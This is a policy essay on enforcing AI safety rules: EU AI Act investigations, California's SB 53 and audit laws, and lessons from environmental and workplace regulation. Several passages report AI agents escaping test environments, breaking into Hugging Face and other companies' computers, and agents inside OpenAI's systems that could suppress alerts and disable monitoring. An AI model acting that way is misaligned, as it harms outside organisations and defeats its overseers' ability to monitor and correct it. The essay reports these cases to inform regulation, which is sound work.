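Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had already described the Commission as investigating the two companies. Virkkunen was more cautious in November, saying that requests for information always come first and that investigations could follow. In late November the Commission was still gathering information and had not announced a fine.

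Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged the EU to use all its powers if the answers proved inadequate. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties rely on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. This is the right priority, because the EU can escalate only when it detects a problem.

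### Whether the Act covers a model under test

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a defence regardless of how careful they were. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers argue the Act did not apply to the agents that attacked outside organisations, because those agents were taking part in tests.

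A Commission official accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but said they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave the Hugging Face attack as an example (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

The Commission's reading makes practical sense, since a company that lets an agent escape onto other people's computers is doing more than research. But the Act's exemption depends on whether the developer has put the model on the market, and an escape may not count as doing so. Only a court can settle the question. If the lawyers are right, the Commission may be unable to fine a signatory for poor containment during tests, even though loss of control is one of the four risks in the code.

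### Whether signing changed what developers do

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the code's third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies. For most of the safety measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. Many developers had therefore already said they followed many of the practices in the draft. Because the comparison relied on what companies published, it shows how familiar the measures were but not how well companies carried them out.

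This overlap makes the code more realistic, but also makes the code's effect hard to measure, as with the White House commitments. No published study separates the effect of signing from what signatories already did, and few developers would make good matched controls. Meta is the only leading American developer that refused outright, and it must obey the same law. Comparing it with signatories would at best show what the code adds to the Act, not their combined effect.

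Reported incidents don't show whether signatories are safer either, because a developer that monitors its agents closely will also discover and report more escapes. Punto Informatico reports that Virkkunen told the scientific panel in October about losses of control at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

xAI offers a small clue that the law had some effect. It finished its overdue safety framework in August 2025, the month the Act's duties began. The timing could be a coincidence, and xAI was also under public pressure to finish. Even if the Act prompted xAI to act, the signature may have added nothing, because the company would have had to assess and reduce its models' risks without it.

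The AI Office is better placed than outside researchers to find out whether the code changed developers' practices. It could ask each developer when it adopted a measure and what it did before, and request internal records to support the answers. If signatories had introduced outside evaluations or stronger security only after August 2025, and Meta had not done so, that would be modest evidence that the code had an effect. If Meta had made the same changes at the same time, the Act itself would be the more likely cause.

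## US state laws on published safety frameworks and optional audits

California lets each AI developer write its own safety framework and then makes it illegal to violate it, whereas independent experts wrote the EU's code. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California law, *SB 53*, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that the state does not approve the frameworks. A lax framework is therefore as lawful as a cautious one, provided it covers the required topics and the company follows it.

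### How SB 53 makes a company's promises binding

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Only "large" developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must publish a safety framework. Kodama and Chen explain that the framework must describe, among other topics, how the company assesses catastrophic risks, works with outside parties and secures its model weights. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage in a single event.

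A large developer that fails to follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies if it publishes no framework, fails to report an incident, or makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties.

The maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that can incur it, whereas the EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its turnover. If a company has promised a month of testing but would lose $20 million by delaying a launch to finish it, a $1 million fine is only a twentieth of what it gains by launching early, even if it is certain to be caught. Reactions from customers and investors, along with other lawsuits, would have to cost it another $19 million to cancel out that gain. The penalty clause does not specify how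 to count violations, so a court could impose far more by counting each day of a breach separately.

The law may therefore contribute most by increasing those other losses. Customers and investors would find it harder to dismiss a judgment that a company broke its own safety rules than a bad score from a campaign group.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries could give officials some warning about unreleased models.

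CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out that the law sets a high bar for what counts as an incident. Kodama and Chen list four kinds:

- a death or injury caused by loss of control over a model
- a catastrophic risk that materialises
- unauthorised access to model weights that leads to death or injury
- a model that deceptively subverts its developer's controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke deception

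An agent that breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone could fall outside all four. The last category might cover some of the recent cases. According to the Associated Press, California states in its complaint against OpenAI that the company found agents inside its own systems that could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. But a developer would first have to decide that this was deception rather than a malfunction.

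CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reports that AI firms often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months afterwards, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. Late disclosure does not prove that anyone broke SB 53, which may not have required a report.

Employees can tell the state about risks that companies do not disclose. SB 53 protects California staff who assess or manage risk when they report a concern, if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also let these staff report concerns anonymously within the company, and give those who do monthly updates on its response.

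An older California law protects any employee who reports a statutory violation to the government or to a suitable person within the company. SB 53 now requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so an engineer with no formal safety role can report a skipped test with legal protection. Before 2026, skipping the test might have violated only company policy.

As Kodama and Chen describe them, neither law lists outside evaluators among the people employees may safely tell about a concern. This gap matters because two of the employees OpenAI dismissed in October believed they had lost their jobs over how they communicated with evaluators. An employee is better protected taking a concern to the attorney general than to METR, although METR's staff would probably understand the problem sooner.

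### Why a company might promise less

Making promises binding gives companies a reason to make weaker ones. If a developer writes that "outside experts will test every new model for at least 20 days," it breaks the law when the experts get only 15. A promise to "arrange outside testing where appropriate" is much harder to violate, and it still describes the company's approach, as SB 53 requires. Lawyers and product teams facing a launch date both have good reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

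A company could also keep two documents, a modest framework to satisfy the law and a more ambitious policy that it describes as voluntary. Readers would still see the ambitious policy, but the state could not fine the company for abandoning it.

Companies also have some reasons to avoid vague frameworks. Those that signed the EU's code must already give European officials more specific information, so a vague Californian framework would save them little work. Customers and prospective employees may also prefer a developer that makes specific commitments. And many frameworks were already vague before SB 53 existed. Hardly any companies had stated when they would pause development, so most had no such commitment to remove.

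Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause is weak evidence that SB 53 caused retreats. It came in February 2026, soon after the law took effect, but press coverage attributed it to competition. A better test would count the promises in each company's safety documents, before and after January 2026, that are specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company broke them. If that number fell in the frameworks SB 53 covers but not in documents it doesn't cover, the law's penalty would be a likely cause.

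### A watchdog's complaint and the state's lawsuit

An early dispute over SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under the company's own framework. A watchdog group claimed that the release broke SB 53 (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance.

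The watchdog could make its accusation because OpenAI had published its framework. This is an advantage over New York's hiring law, under which outsiders could not tell whether an employer owed an audit. But the watchdog could not sue under SB 53. It had to persuade the attorney general to act, and the attorney general would then have to prove what OpenAI's framework required. Companies write these documents for engineers and the public, and no court has yet settled how much say a company gets in interpreting its own words.

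The state's lawsuit against OpenAI nine months later concerned different events, chiefly the attack on Hugging Face. The state made two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, and neither seeks the penalties set out in SB 53. However, the unfair competition law covers unlawful practices, which could in principle include a breach of SB 53.

The choice of law affects how much OpenAI could lose. Attorney General Rob Bonta is suing under older laws and asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court found 80 violations, one for each loss of control that OpenAI reported, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000. SB 53 would allow up to $80 million for the same number. But the older laws let the state seek the profits from risky practices and a court order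 to change those practices, and they don't require proof that OpenAI departed from its framework. Bonta may have found it easier to argue that OpenAI misled and endangered the public than that it violated its own framework.

### California's new rules for auditors

SB 53 does not require independent checks on whether developers follow their safety frameworks. In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws meant to create a profession that could do these checks. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading, because neither law requires developers to commission an audit.

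From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from selling or conducting a "covered" audit in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit is one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the auditor to give the company a signed report on any deficiencies and on whether the company has followed its own internal safety standards. The auditor must also describe what it could not assess and any important gaps in its access.

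The auditor's report would cover whether OpenAI follows its own rules, which none of the company's four embedded evaluators will examine. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require either of them to publish it or send it to the state.

Under the independence rules, an auditor may not have a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgment, and may not review a system it helped design. Someone who held a relevant job at the developer within the past 12 months may not work on the audit. The auditor's staff may not negotiate for a job with the developer during the audit, but they may accept one as soon as it ends. An earlier draft would have made them wait 12 months. Licensed accountants may follow their profession's independence rules instead.

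The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Under AB 1405, reasonable pay for an audit is not in itself a conflict of interest, so auditors still have the incentive to be lenient that the Gujarat trial removed. The state is also not required to repeat any of an auditor's work. It may investigate reports of misconduct, and can then remove the auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. Few people outside the developer and the audit firm will have seen the audit, so complaints will mostly have to come from insiders. AB 1405 at least forbids auditors to retaliate against employees who report violations.

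SB 813 creates an optional higher tier of auditors called independent verification organisations. To qualify, an auditor must show the agency that it has expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing suitable ways to measure them. The company it assesses may pay it at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must report each year on its methods and on changes in its funding that affect its independence. The agency can set procedures to suspend or end an auditor's status for conflicts of interest, misleading reports or lapses in cybersecurity.

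This tier could help a developer find a competent auditor, and an approved organisation would have a reason to protect its status. It could also make audits look more reliable than they are. SB 813 requires the agency to consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers understand the systems best, but they work for the companies that will pay for the audits.

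### What an audit is worth in court

The inducement to commission an audit is a possible advantage if someone later sues over harm. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows how far legislators reduced it as they amended the bill:

| Version of SB 813 | Effect in a lawsuit over harm |
|---|---|
| First AI proposal | A developer whose model held a certificate from an approved private body had an affirmative defence, meaning that proof of the certificate could defeat the claim |
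| Later draft | The court would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise |
| Law as enacted | An audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

Under the final version, an audit gives a developer one more piece of evidence. Mondaq calls the exact meaning of the audit clause unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. Courts could probably have considered a good audit anyway, so the clause may change little. The audit also doesn't have to come from an approved verification organisation, as long as the auditor followed an identified standard, so a developer gains no obvious legal benefit from choosing the more demanding tier.

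The expected saving from an audit in a given year is roughly

q × D × r

where q is the chance that someone sues the developer over a serious harm, D is the damages if it loses, and r is how much the audit reduces its chance of losing. Assume a 5% chance of a suit, damages of $200 million and even odds without an audit. An affirmative defence that always succeeded would cut the chance of losing from 50% to zero and save $5 million a year. If the audit is merely evidence and cuts the chance from 50% to 45%, it saves $500,000. An audit that costs $1 million would pay for itself in the first case but not in the second.

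An audit can also cost a developer more than it saves. An auditor who finds a serious weakness must describe it in the report and keep the records for ten years. If the developer does not fix the weakness and someone is later hurt, the injured person's lawyers could try to obtain the report and argue that the company knew. A developer that expects a clean result therefore has more reason to commission an audit than one that suspects trouble. If audited companies have fewer accidents, part of the difference will be because safer companies were more likely to choose an audit.

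Stronger legal protection would attract more companies to optional audits, but it would also make a lenient auditor more valuable to them. Under the first version of SB 813, someone injured by a badly tested model might have recovered nothing because a private body had been too lenient. Such a large legal advantage is hard to justify while developers choose and pay the auditors who grant it.

Critics of liability protection also object that it rewards paperwork. SB 813's drafting history partly supports them. An earlier draft would have had covered audits assess whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, reliability or security, but under the enacted version they assess internal controls and processes. Responsible Care's certifiers also checked management systems, and researchers found no significant reduction in accidents or emissions. A Californian audit could likewise confirm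 that a developer has followed a framework that requires very little.

The objection is less persuasive when the paperwork records something difficult to do. An auditor who confirms that staff ran a promised test and had the authority to stop the release has checked an important safety measure. Under SB 813, a court can give that audit more weight than one that only confirms that a policy exists. A complete defence would have treated the two audits the same if both had led to certification.

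A 2018 Ohio law gives businesses a stronger incentive by offering them a defence against some lawsuits over stolen data if their security programmes reasonably conformed to a recognised standard. Firms that already met the standard received the same protection as firms that improved to get it, so counting the firms that qualify would not show whether the law improved security. Researchers would need to compare changes in security at Ohio firms with changes at similar firms in states without such a law.

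EPA's Audit Policy also rewarded self-policing with a legal advantage, and firms disclosed mostly minor violations. If AI developers respond the same way, they will audit the systems they are least worried about unless the state decides what an audit must cover.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is broadly similar to SB 53. Kodama and Chen identify two main differences. Under RAISE, developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and their frameworks must contain more detail. The second requirement limits how vague a framework can be. It may also improve frameworks in California, because a developer that operates in both states has little reason to write two. But describing procedures in more detail will not necessarily make them stricter.

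Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. This avoids the main weakness of California's optional system, which is that a developer can skip the audit in a year when it expects embarrassing results. Compulsory audits also don't depend on how a court might treat them in a future lawsuit. They still need honest auditors, though. Gujarat's audits were compulsory, and auditors there still made up pollution readings. The Illinois law's effect will be hard to measure, because the same few developers operate in every state and cannot serve as their own controls.

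### What California may require next

In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required the largest developers to undergo outside audits and be able to shut down their models. On 18 September 2026, after the summer's hacking incidents, he ordered state officials and outside experts to reconsider both ideas. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* notes that the order did not itself require companies to install an emergency shut-off. The order also brought forward the new auditing laws, so the agency must now publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months early, and open the register of auditors during 2027.

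The experts' recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, would replace much of the present approach. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards. Independent testing would be required during training, development and deployment. Developers could no longer comply just by following a weak framework, and the law would not need to reward them for commissioning audits.

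CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would license auditors and consider assigning them to developers. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. This testimony is useful evidence because an auditor has little to gain by casting doubt on its own independence. If the state assigned auditors, it would relieve much of that pressure, at least for those who can rely on the state for future work.

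The experts also propose cutting the deadline for critical incident reports to 48 hours, widening the range of incidents that companies must report, and protecting contractors and former employees who blow the whistle. A surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors would help fund a public computing service. This surcharge seems like a poor choice because it would give developers another reason to prefer a cheap audit. A flat charge on each large developer would raise the money without adding that incentive.

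The most drastic proposal would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model if its developer refused to act. This power could limit the damage in an emergency, which a fine months later cannot do, but it is too severe for ordinary breaches. CalMatters' list of the recommendations includes no increase in SB 53's $1 million fine. California would then have little between that small fine and a shutdown order to use against a company that repeatedly cuts its testing short.

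The recommendations have no legal force until legislators act on them, and legislators cannot introduce bills before 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". In the promise CalMatters quotes, he does not say who should choose the auditors.

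## What the cases share and what carries over to AI developers

California's legislators will soon have to decide whether AI developers may keep choosing their own auditors. Research on AI companies offers little guidance. The older cases offer more, although some of their lessons apply less well to a frontier developer than to a textile plant in Gujarat.

### The eight cases side by side

The last column of the table shows how well the evidence isolates a scheme's effect. "Strong" means the scheme reached firms at random or nearly at random. "Moderate" means researchers compared firms the scheme reached with similar firms it didn't reach, and "weak" means they had no good comparison.

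| Case | What firms had to do | Inducement | Who checked | Measured effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA's Audit Policy | Find, report and fix their own violations | Lower penalties | EPA inspectors, at some plants | Better compliance, especially under frequent inspection, but mostly minor confessions | Moderate |
| Chemical makers and nuclear operators | Follow industry codes stricter than the law | Shared reputation, plus insurance and a strict regulator for nuclear operators | Chemical: members, then hired certifiers. Nuclear: INPO's teams | Chemical: no cut in pollution, perhaps fewer accidents. Nuclear: unknown | Moderate on pollution, weak on the rest |
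| US workplace safety | Obey safety standards | Small fines and bad publicity | Government inspectors | About 9% fewer injuries after a random inspection, and about 30% fewer violations within 50 km of a publicised employer | Strong |
| Gujarat's pollution audits | Submit a yearly audit | Closure for the worst polluters; secure pay and an accuracy bonus for auditors | Randomly assigned auditors, with surprise rechecks | About 80% fewer false passes and somewhat less pollution | Strong on honesty, less so on the size of the fall in pollution |
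| New York's hiring law | Audit software for bias and publish the result | Fines of up to $1,500 per violation | Auditors whom employers hired; a city agency that waited for complaints | 18 of 391 employers posted an audit; effect on bias unknown | Weak |
| AI developers' promises | Test models, protect them and publish safety frameworks | Publicity and the hope of avoiding regulation | Mostly the companies themselves | Average score of 53% on the 2023 promises; change in conduct unknown | Weak |
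| The EU's code of practice | Assess and limit severe risks | Simpler dealings with a regulator that can fine 3% of turnover | The AI Office, and evaluators whom developers choose | None yet | None yet |
| US state laws on AI | Publish a framework and follow it | Fines of up to $1 million; some help in court for audited firms | State officials, whistleblowers and auditors whom developers choose | None yet | None yet |

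All the strong evidence concerns measures that an authority imposed, because researchers can rarely randomize who volunteers. The table alone is therefore not enough to conclude that voluntary schemes work less well than inspections.

### What larger reviews found

Other researchers have looked across many voluntary programmes at once. *Public Voluntary Programs Reconsidered* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2007) covers schemes in which a government offers firms good publicity and technical help for reaching environmental goals. It cites growing evidence that these schemes often have little effect on participants. Coglianese and Nash, in *Motivating without Mandates*, add that studies that do detect an effect generally find a small one. They argue that the most effective programmes depend on community pressure and the threat of regulation.

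Lyon and Maxwell still advise against scrapping these schemes. A modest scheme may be all a government can manage when opponents block stronger rules. Its benefits may also be hard to see, because useful techniques spread to firms that never joined. Suppose a programme teaches its members to cut pollution by 20%, and non-members copy the technique and cut theirs by 18%. Comparing the two groups would show a difference of only two percentage points, although the programme caused nearly all of the improvement. The same could happen in AI if non-signatories adopt tests that signatories have published.

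This argument could excuse almost any disappointing result, so it needs limits. Copying can hide a benefit, but it does not explain why Responsible Care's members did worse than non-members on pollution. Lyon and Maxwell also expect techniques to spread only when the information is not competitively sensitive. AI developers may freely share a test for biological risks but keep secret a safety method that reveals how they train their models.

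A programme's design seems to matter a good deal. *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024) pooled 103 studies of 23 programmes and found that those with more rigorous internal rules and procedures did more to improve their members' environmental and financial performance. *Calling All Volunteers*, a review of industry self-regulation, similarly concludes that members are less likely to free-ride when a programme can monitor them and enforce its rules, and that most programmes fall short of this. However, strict programmes may simply attract better firms, and pooling studies does not correct for this if the original studies did not.

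Evidence on legal enforcement is mixed. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed research on laws, punishments, inspections and other official measures for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that produces systematic reviews of social policy. A search of 41 databases and other sources found 265 eligible studies. These included experiments, before-and-after comparisons and correlations, and some recorded what people said they would do rather than what they did.

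The reviewers sorted the results by type of measure, by whether a study looked at individuals, companies or geographical areas, and by whether it followed them over time. Of 40 possible categories, 19 had enough data for an average effect. Most averages pointed towards less offending but were not statistically significant, and some pointed towards more. Laws had a modest deterrent effect, but only in studies that looked at a single point in time. Punishment tended to deter, but few of the results were significant. Regulatory policy, which includes inspections and an agency's resources, had a consistent effect only on individuals. Older studies and those with weaker methods reported stronger deterrence, which suggests that some of the apparent benefit came from poor research design.

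*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a smaller analysis by much the same team two years later, used 58 studies. It found that regulatory policy was the only measure that significantly deterred companies when used alone, though not consistently. In the earlier review, its effect on companies had not been significant. The conclusion is fragile because it changes this much with the choice of studies, but neither review shows that enforcement is useless. An average for "regulatory policy" would hide the difference between California's inspections, which prevented injuries, and Gujarat's extra inspections, which achieved very little.

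### When independent checks work

Many reformers think independent checking separates the schemes that work from those that don't. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* supports this view. It used data on thousands of American factories to study ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that includes independent verification. Companies that adopted the standard were already cleaner than others, and they improved further afterwards. Earlier evaluations of programmes without verification were much less favourable.

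Other certification schemes have a poorer record. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification* found 37 studies of schemes that certify goods as sustainably produced. Only 14 used methods likely to give credible results, and six of those found an environmental or socioeconomic benefit.

Across the eight cases, independent checks accompanied the clearest successes, in American workplaces and under Gujarat's new audits, but also several failures. Gujarat's old auditors could lose clients by reporting bad news, Responsible Care's certifiers looked at management systems rather than pollution, and New York's agency made little effort to find employers that had published nothing. Gujarat's extra inspections did not depend on the plants' money, but the regulator seldom imposed severe penalties for the violations they found. Responsible Care may also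 have prevented some accidents before it had any outside certifiers.

The failures suggest that an independent check works when the checker can be honest without suffering for it, examines the result itself and reports to somebody who will act. This rule came from the cases, so they cannot also test it. INPO fits it only partly, because the companies it evaluates pay for it and help govern it. If INPO deserves its reputation, expert peers can partly substitute for outside checkers when an accident at one company would hurt the peers' own companies.

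### What is different about AI developers

There are few enough frontier developers for a regulator to deal with each one repeatedly, as responsive regulation requires. But publicizing one developer's violations may do less to influence the others. OSHA's press releases were valuable because they reached many employers, whereas the leading AI developers already follow one another's problems closely. A government may also hesitate to shut down one of the few companies its economy or armed forces depend on.

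Safety at an AI company is also harder to measure than pollution. A regulator can check fairly mechanically whether a developer tested a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, but must judge case by case whether the model is "safe and secure". A specific rule may still require the wrong test, because many AI safety practices are new and researchers don't understand the risks well, as Schuett and colleagues assume.

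Gujarat's auditors could measure airborne particles against the same limit every year, but an AI auditor who reuses last year's test may miss new dangers. Even under the principles-first approach that Schuett and colleagues recommend, some requirements could be specific rules from the start. The best candidates are probably those that don't depend on current testing methods, such as who chooses the evaluator, how many days the evaluator gets and when an incident report is due. Regulators could then update the tests every few months without rewriting the whole law.

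### What competition does to safety spending

Competition can reward safety work, though AI developers often blame it for pressure to cut that work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms use it in their products. Tsoy's example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice.

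The provider first chooses how much to spend on safety training. Each firm then negotiates a fee, decides whether to add training of its own and competes for customers. Everyone maximises profit, and in the basic version only the firms using the model pay for accidents. A firm's cost per unit of output is

a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

where k is the firm's own safety training and n is the provider's, including the model's initial level of safety. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the provider's training transfers to the firm's particular task, and β reflects how quickly training reduces accidents. Training can shrink the part of the cost that depends on b, but not a. The firm adds training until the total, k + n^ρ, reaches

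(β × b × A ÷ λ)^(1 ÷ (1 + β))

where λ is the price of its training and A is the profit it loses when its unit cost rises. If the provider has already done this much, the firm adds nothing.

An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. The agency gains more from this than the industry does, because its rivals lose those customers. Competing firms therefore spend more on safety than they would if they maximised their joint profit. They can even spend more than would be best for firms and consumers together, provided that

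γ² × (m − 1) + γ > 2

where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. If γ is 0.5, this takes at least eight firms. A safety regulator need not worry about such "excess" spending, because the calculation leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers.

More competition can also lower safety spending. Each additional rival reduces a firm's profit, and so the amount it will spend on its own training. Making products more alike has the same effect until they are close substitutes. With five firms, the turning point in Tsoy's formula is a γ of about 0.82. Total spending rises again if there are enough firms, because the provider can then recover the cost of its training from more customers.

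Whatever its customers do, the provider may spend too little on training, because it pays the full cost but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose $10 million of training would be worth $16 million to its customers, and the provider can bargain for half of that through flat subscription fees. It would lose $2 million, so it doesn't do the training, even though the industry as a whole would gain $6 million. Tsoy finds that charging by usage further weakens the provider's incentive.

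In the model, a legal minimum for safety never reduces total safety spending, although a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy contrasts this with an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, in which weak regulation backfired. Shifting existing liability from the customers to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider passes the cost on. New liability encourages safety spending if training can prevent the accidents it covers. If training can't prevent them, the extra cost mainly reduces profits and may reduce safety spending too.

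These results come from equations rather than data, and Tsoy states several limits. The model covers small, fairly frequent errors but not catastrophes. Tsoy assumes that firms are alike and that AI doesn't let one of them drive out the others. Tsoy also assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly, whereas AI regulators face the problem of partly enforced rules.

The competition in the model is also between the provider's customers. Tsoy argues in an appendix that several rival providers would charge lower fees but invest as much in safety. That version still has no release dates, so no provider can gain by launching first. It also assumes that extra safety training never makes an AI model less useful. The model is a good reason to expect business customers to demand reliable chatbots, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a frontier developer will finish its tests while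 a rival prepares to launch.

### What a fine has to outweigh

A developer in a race compares the possible penalty with what it gains by launching early. Suppose that cutting its tests short is worth $50 million to a company with a turnover of $20 billion. The legal maximums have very different effects:

| Penalty | Amount | Chance of paying it that would deter the company |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, one violation | $1 million | None: even a certain fine is too small |
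| SB 53, if a court counted 100 violations | $100 million | Above 50% |
| EU AI Act, maximum fine | $600 million | Above 8.3% |
| EU AI Act, a tenth of the maximum | $60 million | Above 83% |

The European penalty is clearly stronger, but the last row shows how much its effect depends on the fines the Commission actually imposes, and the Commission has not yet set a precedent. The $50 million estimate of the gain may also be too low, since a company of this size takes in about $55 million a day. If launching early were worth a tenth of one month's revenue, or $167 million, the chance of paying the maximum EU fine would have to exceed 28% for the expected fine to outweigh the gain.

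Taking away the profits from a breach, as California is trying to do in its case against OpenAI, is a weak deterrent by itself. A company that gains $50 million from a breach and loses only that amount if caught still comes out ahead on average, because it sometimes keeps the money. If the court adds a $1 million fine, complying is more profitable only when the chance of losing the case exceeds 98%.

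The largest possible harms exceed any penalty a developer could pay. If a release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion, so a precaution costing $300 million is worth taking for the public. But a developer with $100 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $100 million, and it would skip the precaution if it cared only about money. Raising the fine would not help, because the company could not pay it. For harms of this size, a regulator has to check the precautions before release instead of relying on punishment afterwards.

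### Matching the inducement to the practice

The practices that governments ask of AI developers vary in cost and in how easily outsiders can see them. The costs in this table are rough judgements, because developers publish little about what safety measures cost.

| Practice | Cost to the developer | What outsiders can see | Inducement the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Low | The whole document | A public deadline and a list of questions to answer |
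| Reporting incidents | Little paperwork, but possible lawsuits and embarrassment | Little, unless a victim or employee speaks out | Lower penalties for prompt reports, and a real chance of detection for those who stay silent |
| Outside evaluation | Moderate | That it happened, but often not how thorough it was | Evaluators whom the developer does not choose, with some repeat tests |
| Securing model weights | High | Almost nothing | Confidential expert inspections, backed by a regulator |
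| Delaying a release | Potentially very high | The delay, but often not the test results behind it | A rule that binds rivals too, with a power to stop the release |

Publicity is a suitable way to press developers on their safety frameworks, but most of the frameworks that companies published after the AI Seoul Summit left out the hardest decisions. A law should therefore specify which questions companies must answer in them. OSHA's press releases worked best where workers had bargaining power. Skilled AI researchers can easily move to a rival, so they might put similar pressure on a developer with a poor framework, though nobody has tested this.

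Regulators should reward companies for reporting incidents honestly, because the company usually knows more about an incident than anyone else. EPA's penalty discounts excluded the most harmful violations, but AI regulators most need to hear about serious incidents, so any discount they offer should cover them. Regulators also need other ways of learning about incidents, such as employees with whistleblower protection and reports from companies attacked by an AI agent. Because developers sometimes fail to notice when an AI agent escapes, the duty to report should come with a duty to monitor.

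The Gujarat trial supports not letting developers choose their outside evaluators, and paying evaluators from a common fund. A second team could also repeat a sample of the tests on the same version of the model. Gujarat's accuracy bonus would be harder to copy, because evaluating a model takes more judgement than measuring a pollutant. Random assignment would help less if only a few organisations had the necessary skills, since each would expect to be assigned the same developers again.

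Publishing the details of a company's defences would help thieves, so publicity is a poor way to improve the security of model weights. INPO's private evaluations, backed by a regulator, are the closest precedent. Inspectors could try to steal the weights with the company's permission, which would test its security directly and avoid the weakness of Responsible Care's certifiers. A subsidy may also be justified, because a theft could harm many people who are not the developer's customers. Tsoy's model supports subsidies when a provider's safety spending benefits others, although it concerns a different kind of safety.

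Delaying a release is the practice least suited to voluntary promises, as Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause suggests. The power to keep a model off the market is a stronger incentive than most fines. A company that earns a quarter of its $20 billion annual revenue in Europe would lose about $417 million in sales if it were excluded from that market for a month. The closest evidence comes from the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, where the operator replaced its leaders only after the regulator had shut down the reactors.

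Peach Bottom is a single case, and reactors cannot move abroad. A regulator with this power could hold back useful models by mistake, particularly while the tests are unreliable. It would also have little control over developers that don't sell in its market. If those rivals are close behind, a delay at home may hurt the careful developer badly and reduce the danger only slightly. The case for such a rule therefore depends on how many of the leading developers it can cover.

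## Whether AI regulators need behavioural and decision research

Most of the inducements that look promising for AI developers come from other industries, and hardly anyone has tested them on AI developers. A regulator could try to find out which ones work. Behavioural research would show how companies and their staff respond to rules, checks and messages, and decision research would show how they weigh options, risks and deadlines. But a regulator with a fixed budget that hires a psychologist can hire one fewer engineer or inspector.

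### What officials get wrong about firms

Officials often guess wrongly about what moves people and firms. When day-care centres in Haifa fined parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late. In Gujarat, doubling inspections of industrial plants barely raised compliance with pollution rules. Both policies sounded sensible, and researchers found the problems by comparing the results with those of similar groups where the policy had not changed.

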